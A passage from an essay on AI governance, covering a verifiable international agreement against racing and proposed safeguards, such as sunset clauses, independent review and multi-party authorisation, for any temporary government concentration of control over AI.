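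Their own proposal is an agreement that each side can verify. They argue that if states understood the dangers of racing, each would prefer to hold back as long as it believed the other would too. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Real governments may value winning far more than this, and a state that valued winning above 10 would race whatever it expected the other to do. An agreement would reduce racing without giving one domestic authority control over the most powerful systems, although inspectors would need access to data centres in both countries.

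The need for speed is therefore a good reason to make institutions faster and to decide in advance who may act. It supports a short concentration of authority much better than a permanent one.

### Safeguards for a temporary concentration

Several of these writers have suggested limits in case a government needs to take temporary central control of AI, and those limits address the same questions that any other emergency law raises.

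| Question | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
| Who holds the powers | A public-private partnership in preference to nationalisation; several senior officials, none with too much power to act alone (Forethought) |
| What they may do | Written rules that require AI to follow the law and forbid its use for personal or party gain (Forethought) |
| How it ends | Emergency declarations that lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed (Rozenshtein); automatic shutdown of AI systems introduced for the crisis |
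| Who reviews | Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments (Forethought); independent boards that can withdraw permission |

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes the automatic shutdown and the independent boards, along with public reports on how the state uses such systems. It warns that contact-tracing apps and predictive policing adopted in a crisis can become routine. A sunset clause for AI therefore needs to cover both the legal power and the software, since the software may keep running after the power ends.

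These proposals are less useful for deciding who should declare the emergency. Rozenshtein's worry that a president's own AI might assess the threat suggests that the decision should rest partly with a body that has its own technical staff and can examine the evidence itself. Otherwise a legislature might vote on time but have only the information produced by the executive's systems.

Any limit can fail if the person it restrains can remove it. Rozenshtein concedes that a president could veto a 30-day rule, and that officials might approve an AI system's decisions without really examining them. The Forethought authors accept that a powerful leader could dismantle many of their safeguards, but argue that no leader acting alone could remove some others, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers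 and make sure nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup.

Bostrom's idea of "structured transparency" could help here. He suggests designing a surveillance system to work only when several independent parties give permission, and to show each official only the information he needs. The same design could enforce a time limit. An emergency AI system might need new authorisation every month from both the legislature and a court, and stop if either refused. A government that controlled the data centres might still get around this, but it would have to break the system openly, which would warn everyone else.
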